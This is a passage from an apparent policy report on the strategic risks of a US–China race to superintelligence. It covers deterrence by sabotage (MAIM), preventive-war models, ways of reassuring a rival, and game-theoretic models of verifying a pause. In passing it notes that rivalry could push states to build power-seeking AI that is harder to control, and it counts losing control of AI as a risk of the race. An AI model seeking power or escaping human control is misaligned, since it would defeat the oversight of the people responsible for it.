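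The threat of retaliation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American nuclear policy review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war.

Delaney later put rough probabilities on the main steps of the argument:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
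| If so, China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that MAIM works as predicted. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). They are one researcher's judgments, but they suggest that the threats could well lead to attacks without making the United States back down. The 70% depends on timing, because Delaney expects China to notice American progress before it is too late. If a very fast recursion halved that figure, the chance that MAIM works would fall to about 13%.

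### How long deterrence could last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that this kind of deterrence would probably be temporary. Sabotaging large data centres doesn't stop researchers from improving algorithms or engineers from improving chips. Developers are also learning to spread training over several sites. At some point they may no longer need huge data centres to surpass today's most advanced AI, which would make their projects harder to find and attack.

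The threat of sabotage might become more dangerous before it stopped working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to protect important AI projects better as the stakes rise, perhaps by using AI to find and fix weaknesses in their software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage no longer worked, a state would have only missiles left and no safer way to send a warning. It might then fire on a site because it wrongly believed its rival was training its most advanced system there.

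Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to a more stable, verifiable arrangement. Its value therefore depends on what governments do with the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers could use that time to make AI safer, but that rivalry might push states to build AI that seeks power over their enemies, which could make the AI harder to control. They can't say which effect would be larger, and consider deterrence worth studying further despite the risks.

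### Whether any race would be as dangerous

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence. A government that fears a rival's breakthrough might attack whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) gives this argument some support, since the long period of uncertainty that worries her would be dangerous even without MAIM.

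MAIM could change how governments respond to the uncertainty, even though it doesn't create it. In an ordinary race, a false alarm might lead a government to spend more on AI or test it less. Under MAIM, the government would also have attack plans ready and would have publicly threatened to use them. Suppose states would attack after one in 20 false alarms without MAIM, but after one in five with it. The 95 false alarms in the earlier example would then lead to about five mistaken attacks without MAIM and 19 with it. Inspections agreed under MAIM would have to cut false alarms by more than three-quarters to bring mistaken attacks below the level without MAIM. These rates are invented, but any defence of MAIM depends on the gain in information outweighing the greater readiness to attack.

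Much of the case for red lines and regular talks depends on what states would do without them. Hendrycks and Khoja think states would attack without any agreed rules, in which case red lines and talks could only help. Mazarr sees little sign so far that the American or Chinese government is thinking about such attacks. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. Most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr grants that this could change if one side came to see a single, profound threshold ahead.

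Mazarr instead proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep up in AI, and make its society and AI infrastructure harder to disrupt. The AGI Rideout strategy that Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026 also relies on resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Neither strategy is meant to win the race or limit its speed.

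These strategies can work with worse intelligence than MAIM requires, because nobody has to identify the right moment to attack. But they depend more on slow progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and expects many of its advantages to take years to become useful power. If a three-month recursion brought a decisive strategic advantage, a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep, and only defences already in place would help.

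The two approaches could also interfere with each other. Mazarr recommends hiding, dispersing and hardening AI infrastructure so that no attack can succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival that hardened its projects and refused inspections as hostile. If one government followed Mazarr's advice and its rival followed MAIM, the rival could see these precautions as preparation for a bid for dominance, and the precautions would make that suspicion harder to check.

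## Preventive attack when power is expected to shift

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* explains why two governments can end up fighting even when they agree on who is stronger today, who will be stronger in five years and what a war would cost. Fearon wrote about AGI thirty years later.

War harms both sides, so there is normally a settlement that both prefer to it. Suppose states A and B dispute something worth 100 points. A would have a 70% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 points by fighting. War is then worth 50 points to A and 10 to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 90. They may still fail to reach one if either bluffs about its strength. Fearon's other main explanation for war is a commitment problem, which can arise without bluffing. It occurs when a state would later have good reason to break a promise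 and nobody could force it to keep its word.

Suppose B is growing, so that A's chance of winning will soon fall to 30%. Ten of the 100 points are at stake before the shift. The other 90 are at stake after it, and the two states will divide those according to their chances of winning. Even if B hands over all ten points now, A can expect only 27 of the later 90, for a total of 37, while fighting now is worth 50. If B could commit to giving A 45 of the later points, it would prevent the war and be far better off than if they fought. But A knows that once B is stronger, B will have no reason to give up more than 27.

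The danger depends on how large the shift is and how soon it comes. If A's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A could expect 55 points from peace and would not attack. A also would not attack if its chance fell to 30% but the fall was distant enough for 40 of the points to be at stake beforehand, because B could then offer A 58 in total. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay that applies Fearon's reasons for war to AI, adds national pride as another obstacle, because leaders may refuse a deal that requires them to trade away sovereignty.

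### Build-ups that rivals can't see

Fearon's argument takes the shift in power as given. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a state's decision to invest in its military, which other states can deter. If other states can see the investment, the state expects them to attack once it begins, so it doesn't invest and there is no war. If they can't see it, the state may hope to finish a weapon before they find out. Rivals who suspect this may attack without conclusive evidence.

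The earlier calculation of what a warning is worth can be turned into a general threshold. An attack looks worthwhile when

belief that the rival is near success × chance that the attack works × loss averted > cost of attacking.

With a loss of 100, a 50% chance of success and a cost of 20, the belief must exceed 20/(0.5 × 100), or 40%.

Now suppose that building the weapon costs B 40 points and that having it is worth 60. If A can see B building, A will attack, and B will finish only half the time. Building then brings B 30 points on average for a cost of 40, so B doesn't try. If A can see nothing, neither side can settle on a fixed policy. B would build if it knew A would never attack, and A would attack if it knew B was building. In equilibrium each side keeps the other guessing:

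| What A can see | Chance that an attack works | How often B builds | How often A attacks | Share of attacks that hit a B that isn't building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 50% | Never | Never | No attacks |
| Nothing | 50% | 40% | 67% | 60% |
| Nothing | 100% | 20% | 33% | 80% |

The bottom row matches one of Debs and Monteiro's less obvious conclusions. When preventive attacks are more effective, they are more likely to hit states that aren't arming, because an attacker with a reliable weapon will act on weaker suspicions.

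Their main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They argue that a rational government could have ordered it on poor evidence, because Washington expected the war's cost to be low and feared a large shift in power if Iraq got the bomb. The explanation depends heavily on the expected cost. If Washington had expected a cost of 60 in the example above, even certainty would not have justified an attack.

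Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* describes large, rapid power shifts caused by economic growth as rare. A shift caused by AI may be partly of this kind, because private companies build most AI for commercial reasons, and a government that fears an attack may be unable or unwilling to stop them. In Debs and Monteiro's model, transparency keeps the peace because the observed state can choose not to build. If nobody makes that choice, a clear view of the rival's progress only confirms that power is about to shift, and the two states again face Fearon's commitment problem.

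### Waiting until the last moment

A state that suspects a secret weapons programme can revisit the decision to attack over time. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe 2016) models two states that bargain repeatedly while one of them can work on a nuclear weapon. The other has imperfect information about the work and its progress. Unless they reach a deal, the observer waits to attack until success seems imminent, because war is destructive and the programme may stall.

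Much of what follows depends on chance, because the programme may advance sooner than expected and the observer may learn of this late or not at all. The model can therefore produce a surprise bomb, a crisis over suspected progress or a war against a programme that was not close to success. The danger of war in the model ends once the bomb exists. The proof in Bas and Coe's online appendix shows that the observer then offers its newly armed rival just enough to make fighting pointless.

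Bas and Coe find that a nuclear programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, affect how rivals respond, whereas earlier studies had found little connection between progress and the risk of attack. Israel's strike on the Osirak reactor in 1981 fits their account, since it came shortly before the reactor was due to start up. Bas and Coe also warn that measures against proliferation can backfire. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, better intelligence, sabotage or a stronger ability to attack may discourage one state from seeking a bomb and encourage another.

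Waiting gets riskier as the expected arrival date gets closer. Let "near success" mean that the rival will finish before the observer's next chance to act, and suppose the rival is equally likely to finish in any month. The belief then depends on the median wait and on how often the observer gets a reliable, up-to-date report:

| Median wait for the rival's success | Belief if the next report is a year away | Belief if the next report is a month away |
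|---|---|---|
| Five years | 13% | 1% |
| Two years | 29% | 3% |
| One year | 50% | 6% |
| Six months | 75% | 11% |

With yearly reports, the observer's belief that the rival will succeed before the next report passes 40% once the median wait for success drops below about 16 months. With monthly reports, the observer can hold off until the median wait is about six weeks. Frequent reports can therefore offset much of the pressure to attack when the rival is expected to succeed soon.

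A nearer finish date makes an attack more tempting only if the rival has not already finished, and old reports make that less certain. If the median wait was six months and the latest evidence is five months old, there is a 44% chance that the rival has already finished. If an attack is useless once the rival has finished, its overall chance of working falls from 50% to 28%, and the threshold rises to 71%.

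### How information and concealment move the threshold

Better information can cause attacks as well as prevent them. The table compares a relaxed government, which initially sees a 30% chance that its rival is near success, with an anxious one, which initially sees a 50% chance. Good intelligence has an 80% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate, as in the earlier recursion example. If the rival conceals its progress, the detection rate falls to 30%.

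| Government | No intelligence | Good intelligence | Rival conceals its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed (30%) | No attack | Attack after an alarm (belief 77%), not otherwise (9%) | Attack after an alarm (56%), not otherwise (25%) |
| Anxious (50%) | Attack | Attack after an alarm (89%), not otherwise (18%) | Attack after an alarm (75%) and without one (44%) |

With good intelligence, the relaxed government attacks in 31% of cases rather than never, and the anxious government attacks in 45% of cases rather than always. Concealment can also make an attack more or less likely. It halves the number of alarms the relaxed government receives, but it leads the anxious government to attack whether or not there is an alarm, because the absence of one is no longer reassuring.

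Hiding the location of the work has a more consistent effect than hiding its progress. If an attacker doesn't know where to aim, the chance of success might fall from 50% to 25%, which would raise the threshold for attacking from 40% to 80% certainty about the rival's progress. Below a 20% chance of success, even complete certainty would not justify an attack. A laboratory that moves into an undisclosed building hides both its location and its progress.

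### When AGI could lead to an attack

Burdette and Demelash name four variables that affect the risk of preventive attack. Three fit into the threshold in obvious ways: the character of the shift in power, how well an attack would work and what it would cost. The fourth, which changes the expected loss, is how inevitable leaders think conflict with the rival is, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger. If leaders see only a 50% chance that a stronger rival would exploit its power, the expected loss falls from 100 to 50 and the threshold rises to 80%.

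According to the final version of the study, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, an attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, the state that is behind has less reason to attack because it can hope to catch up.

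The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, examines three scenarios and puts the probability of war low in absolute terms. It also finds that a state would be more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that China would attack because the United States is about to win the race.

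Invented numbers can show one way this could happen. A state without AGI may doubt that the technology will work at all. If it sees a 20% chance that a rival will succeed, and an attack would work half the time, the expected gain from attacking is 10 points, well below the 20 points it would lose by attacking. A state that already has AGI knows that the technology works and may be able to use it to plan a better attack. Suppose it sees a 60% chance that the rival will soon follow, and an attack would work 80% of the time. Even if the rival's success would set it back only 50 points instead of 100, because its lead is at stake and not its survival, the expected gain is 24 points. The difference comes mostly from seeing that the technology is real.

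Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues also treats preventive attack as the most likely path from an AGI race to war. For war to occur, something about the race would have to make leaders want to use force, and then deterrence would have to fail. Because both depend on beliefs, Mueller gives less weight to the true rate of progress. The threshold also depends on beliefs, since a government that wrongly believes its rival is six months from success makes the same calculation as one that is right.

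RAND's exercises offer some support for this. Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures.

Mueller therefore advises a leading state not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. The US government can do little to prevent overselling, because companies and individuals seeking investment have a strong incentive to make bold claims. Clark warns that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could make those leaders more willing to attack. But keeping quiet would not remove the danger, because if AI does advance quickly, leaders will find out anyway and have less time to think about how to respond.

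### The Manhattan Trap

The most direct link between racing and war comes from Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*. The case for an American race to superintelligence rests on two premises: the first state to get it will have a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and act to protect themselves. But if both are true, China will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack before it is finished. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which the United States could avoid a serious risk of war, and problems with each:

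- China might not understand what superintelligence would mean. In that case it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide how far it has got. The project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away.
- China might expect to win. The race would then have to be very close, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety.

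Security poses a similar dilemma. If Chinese spies can steal the project's results, the United States loses its lead. But if they can't, China has more reason to attack, and concentrating the project in a few secure sites makes it easier to destroy in one strike. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

The premises give China a motive to attack, but they don't guarantee that an attack would be worthwhile. Until superintelligence exists, American nuclear forces can still retaliate. Katzke and Futerman reply that China might expect a limited cyberattack or conventional strike to stay limited. How much this strengthens their argument depends on how leaders compare nuclear war with living under a dominant rival. Suppose a limited attack has a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war. If leaders consider the two outcomes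 equally bad, the risk adds 10 points to the expected harm of attacking and raises the threshold to 60%. If they consider nuclear war five times as bad, the total expected harm is 70 points and no attack is worthwhile.

The second escape route is also more open than Katzke and Futerman suggest. A state probably couldn't hide the existence of a huge project, but few outsiders anticipated DeepSeek's R1 or Anthropic's acceleration in 2026, so a rival might know about the project but have little idea how close it was to success. This wouldn't make the United States safe, because strong suspicion without firm evidence is the situation Debs and Monteiro consider dangerous.

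### Doubts about preventive war

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts war among the three main dangers of a race, alongside being overtaken and losing control of AI, but raises several doubts about preventive attack. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. If a leader sees only a 10% chance that superintelligence is possible, their estimate of the chance that a rival is about to build it can't exceed 10%, far below the threshold for attack.

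That protection could vanish quickly. Rendall and colleagues think states would be much more likely to risk war if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. A leader who had never taken the idea seriously would then have to decide in a hurry. Some leaders already talk as though winning the AI race would be decisive. The paper quotes Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but also notes that the United States has allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Allowing these sales suggests that the US government is not sure Trump's slogan is true.

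Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear-armed rival's data centres over activity that looks harmless. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis and might do so again to deny a rival a decisive strategic advantage.

Appearing harmless does not reliably protect a nuclear programme from attack. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes on such programmes, and many of the targets were officially peaceful and under international inspection. But the best-known targets, such as Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so this record is weak evidence of how China and the United States would treat each other.

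China may not want to stop an American project. Mueller suggests that its leaders might follow a "fast follower" strategy, letting American companies do the expensive pioneering and then putting the results to better use. That would give China a reason to spy on the companies rather than bomb them. If China expected to recover 70 of the 100 points by copying, an attack could prevent a loss of only 30. With a 50% chance of success, China's expected gain would be at most 15, which is less than it would lose by attacking. The strategy assumes that a lead doesn't last, so a fast transition to superintelligence would undermine it.

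AI could also contribute to a war that starts for other reasons. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because of the island's role in chipmaking. Mueller notes that either side might then attack the other's AI industry simply because it is valuable.

### Reassuring a rival in time

The final version of Burdette and Demelash's study, as quoted by Clark, recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, which can make an attack less likely to work. These take time to build, and a rival can watch the work by satellite. If they will cut an attack's chance of success from 50% this year to 25% next year, the level of belief needed to justify an attack will rise from 40% to 80%. A rival whose belief is 60% would then have reason to attack this year but not next year, so building the defences could provoke an attack before they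 are finished.

A leading state can also try to reduce what its rival expects to lose. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it the power to. They use "trampling" to mean using such power to destroy a country's independence.

Partial reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. A rival fears trampling only if it believes that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, that the United States will get one and that the United States would use it to trample the rival. Suppose China puts these probabilities at 70%, 90% and 70%, which multiply to 44%. With the usual numbers, this is just above the 40% threshold for an attack. If American measures cut the third probability to 60%, the product falls to 38% and an attack no longer looks worthwhile. If China were certain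 of the first two points, the United States would have to bring the third probability below 40%, which is much harder.

Patell and Guest describe two reasons why a rival might not believe American promises. The first is that a large shift in power could make a promise worth breaking. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 60 points from dominating a rival and lose 5 for breaking a public promise. It would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. American voters might not punish a president for this, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. The second reason is that intentions change. A sincere president may leave office, or may come to see dominance differently once it is achievable.

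The measures that Patell and Guest discuss differ in how much a rival could observe, and how soon:

| Measure | What a rival could observe | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and diplomacy | The words, but not whether a stronger government would keep them | Days to months |
| Respect for other countries' sovereignty in the rules that AI models follow | A published document, but not how a secret military model behaves | Months to write, longer to test |
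| New limits on who can order the use of force | A public law, but not whether officials would obey it in secret | Probably years |
| Hardware that prevents AI from having certain capabilities | Very little, unless inspectors can examine the chips | Probably years |

The fastest measures in the table also appear to be the easiest to break, though the timings are rough judgments. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about "foreclosure guarantees", which would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Such a guarantee would directly ease Fearon's commitment problem, because the rival would not have to trust anyone's future intentions. The most effective versions may depend on technology that doesn't exist yet, and a state that expects a transition of a few months can't wait for it.

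Mueller mentions a cruder option that uses existing technology, which is to deliberately leave American AI facilities open to attack. A rival has less reason to strike now if it expects to still be able to strike later, and it could check much of this vulnerability by satellite. However, the government would have to persuade private companies to accept the danger, and Mueller points out that no state can maximise both the protection that comes from hardening its facilities and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue for as long as both sides behave well.

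If AGI is ten years away, the United States has time to reassure rivals by passing laws, designing hardware and building a reputation for restraint, but several presidents will have to honour the policy. If AGI is two years away, a single president might be in charge throughout, but most of the measures that a rival could check would not be ready. Patell and Guest note, however, that a rival which expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does, so a five-year guarantee might be enough against a three-year lead.

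## Verifying a pause and how long verification can hold

Many promises do little to reassure a rival unless the rival can check them, but the state making them often has good reasons to keep inspectors out. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is a general problem. In Gan's summary, the transparency that proves a state is complying can also threaten its security.

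Suppose two countries agree to limit their mobile missiles. Inspectors can't confirm the total if they may visit only one base. Letting them go anywhere would solve that, but it would also show them where every missile is, which an attacker would want to know. The agreement can work only if some level of access would expose cheating without helping an attack.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this idea to AI in Kreps and colleagues. A technology is hard to inspect if outsiders can't tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and if it is so widely used in the economy and the armed forces that inspectors would learn far more than they need to. Warships and military aircraft have long been easy to tell from civilian ones. Nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's conventional forces. AI meets both conditions. To tell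 a military model from a civilian one, inspectors would probably have to see its algorithms, its training data and the plans for using it. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect an "IAEA for AI" to fail.

The argument is stronger against limits on military AI than against a pause. To enforce a ban on certain military uses, inspectors must be able to recognise those uses. They would not need to do so under a treaty that stops all advanced training, because any such training would break the rules, whoever ordered it and for whatever purpose. But they would still have to enter data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, so the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe remains.

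### A cartel instead of a treaty

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would require every military AI system to carry a verifiable digital mark, run on distinct hardware or isolated networks, and make decisions in ways people can follow. Members would audit each other's military systems and share advanced military AI only with countries that accepted the same standards. They model the cartel on the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their exports and impose stricter conditions on outsiders.

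They take some encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, both had moved their missiles into hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, while space agencies kept their launchers above ground to carry heavier loads. This made the two kinds of rocket easy to tell apart, although nobody had done it to help inspectors.

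Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year outside it. Governments are also large customers for AI and could choose to buy only from companies that met the standards.

The cartel's mark identifies only the systems that carry it, so a government that wanted to hide a military system would leave the mark off. Vaynman and Volpe only partly answer this weakness. They expect audits to deter such evasion, and think the required features would become costly to remove once developers had built them in. They also accept that the cartel can work only if no member can keep an advance secret for long, cheating brings only a limited gain, and the rules don't expose important company secrets. Even a successful cartel would leave the speed of AI development unchanged, so it can't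 replace a pause.

### What inspectors would check

The most detailed proposal for a pause is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its timetable has the United States and China reaching an agreement in 2029, followed by a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

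Astral Codex Ten, whose author wrote part of the scenario, says the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime. Under this regime, each country declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, developers train models only in audited clusters, and both countries make their research transparent.

| Check | What it could establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | Whether a country has declared all its compute | Smuggled chips and small hidden sites |
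| Data-centre audits | Whether the declared chips are there and what they are doing | Inspectors may learn commercial and military secrets |
| Training records | How much compute a model took, and whether it broke a limit | Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute |

Chip counts are probably the verification method closest to ready, because Epoch AI could already trace most of the leading chips to their owners without government help. A count could still miss small hidden sites.

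Audits have been tried only on a small scale. The nearest precedent is METR's study of Anthropic, which the company agreed to. Companies would be less willing to cooperate with a foreign government's inspectors. Disclosing training records would require the biggest change in practice, because laboratories usually treat even the amount of compute they used as a trade secret.

Governments have not yet built much of this verification capacity. IFP recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity together. It also reports that in July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination.

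*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts the full text of a treaty. It lists leaks of sensitive information through verification and the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks, but argues for accepting them because a race would be more dangerous.

A 1989 American assessment of the START nuclear treaty, which Gan cites, divided verification into three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. The proposals for AI deal mostly with collecting information, while Gan's model is about having enough time to respond.

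### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose two countries agree to pause and the follower secretly carries on. A secret advance meant to succeed before the other side can respond is called a breakout. The time the leader has to respond is at most the time the follower needs to catch up.

Each month, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a*, and ideas that spread from the leader close a share *d* of the remaining gap. If the gap is *G*, the follower gains *a* + *dG* a month. Its progress is fastest at the start, when there is most to copy, and slows towards *a* as the gap closes.

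Closing a tiny slice of the gap takes the size of the slice divided by the follower's speed at that point. Adding up the slices, from the full gap at the moment of the halt down to zero, gives

catch-up time = (1/*d*) × ln(1 + *u*), where *u* = *dG*/*a*.

Here *G* is the gap at the moment of the halt, so *u* compares what the follower gains from the leader's ideas with what it gains from its own research at that moment. For this simple version of the model to match the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time in Gan's example, *u* must be about 3.9 and *d* about 13% a month.

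If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower at first gains almost 17 points a month, about 13 from the leader's ideas and 3.4 from its own research. When half the gap is left, it gains only ten points a month. Closing the first 50 points takes less than four months, and closing the last 50 takes more than eight.

A pause freezes the gap but doesn't stop compute from growing. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower could therefore do its own research twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two. Doubling *a* halves *u*, so the formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 months after two.

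Gan's full model also lets research speed up during the catch-up itself, so it has no such simple formula. Its numerical solutions are close to these figures:

| Time since the pause began | Capability gap | Catch-up time after a breakout |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | Unchanged | 12 months |
| One year | Unchanged | 8.61 months |
| Two years | Unchanged | 5.74 months |

A government that watched only the capability gap would see no change and might think itself as safe as on the first day. It might also keep a detection standard that no longer worked. For example, inspectors who had promised to find any breakout within a year would meet that standard if they took ten months to find one that began in month 12, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found it.

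### Slowing down without an agreement

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, though he does not want them to stop. He thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express), he insists that the slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. To protect their lead, he would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment and prevent model theft and unauthorised distillation.

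The proposal therefore assumes that the lead is large enough to allow a slowdown and that the leading countries can preserve it without China's consent. Gan's model partly supports this. A leader that slows down without stopping stays ahead if it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, this takes only about 0.85% of the leader's compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But a leader that slows this much ends up barely ahead, with no time to respond to anything. Export controls and better security would help. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving the spread of ideas lengthens it to 14.9.

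Some ways of slowing down unilaterally could backfire. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk of catastrophe gets too high. Without a follower, the rule cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a follower racing, it raises the overall chance from 80% to 97%, because it delays the leader late in the transition and lets an uncontrolled rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. These figures depend on very pessimistic assumptions about the danger, but the mechanism would still matter if the danger were smaller.

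For verification, Amodei relies on outside evaluators who would work inside each leading company with access like an employee's. They could check how a company trains and safeguards its models as well as test the finished product. He would start with companies in democratic countries and seek coordination with authoritarian countries later. His follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, covers principles for legislation and steps Anthropic itself is taking. Evaluators could show Americans that American companies were slowing down, but they would give the United States no information about Chinese laboratories unless China accepted them too.

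### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Gan then asks whether both countries would accept an agreement and keep it. The model gives each of them these payoffs before the cost of monitoring, with the leader's first:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which they share equally if they make the same choice. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

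This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries advance and each gets 1.0. With monitoring, a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. It would want to, because racing is worth 1.0 to it, compared with 0.6 for waiting while the rival advances. So a country that cheats and is caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2.

Suppose monitoring detects a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, and the response window is *w* months. The chance that a breakout goes undetected for the whole window is e^(−*mw*), so the average payoff from cheating is 1 + 2.2e^(−*mw*). Deterrence requires this payoff to be no more than the 2.5 that a country gets by complying. *mw* must therefore be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383, which means *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*.

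Each side gains 1.5 points by cooperating instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces each side's payoff by 27*m*. Neither will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring rate needed | Cost to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
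|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race and get a payoff of 1.0 than pay for the inspections. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium at every earlier date, as it is in Fudenberg and Koh's race between two firms, so the test shows when an agreement is possible, not whether governments will reach one.

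In this example, monitoring at the required rate would catch only 32% of breakouts in time at the start of the pause. That is enough to deter a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, and each country would lose 5.2 points as a result, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. A government that feared for its survival would probably want a better chance of detection than 32%, but in this example the losses from much heavier monitoring would exceed the gains from the agreement.

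### What changes the end date

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The full-speed transition takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |
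| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Halving the cost of monitoring cuts the shortest workable window to 3.45 months, so the agreement can hold until month 31.8 of the planned 36. After that, the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, and the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost raises the shortest workable window to 13.8 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day.

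Safety research is matched when the follower does as much as the leader and both verify this. In Gan's simulations, matching cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, the same cut lowers the risk under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8%. Cooperation is then worth more, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will pay for more monitoring. A window of 5.44 months is enough. The result holds only if verifying the safety research doesn't raise the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

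The length of the transition matters a great deal for sabotage and preventive attack but hardly matters here, partly because Gan keeps the follower's six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time the same in both cases. A slower transition does make the pause less useful. After 36 months of mutual restraint, the chance of catastrophe is 10.3% with the slower transition and 2.3% with the faster one, mostly because the follower does less safety research in the slower case. Matching that research lowers the 10.3% to 1.5%.

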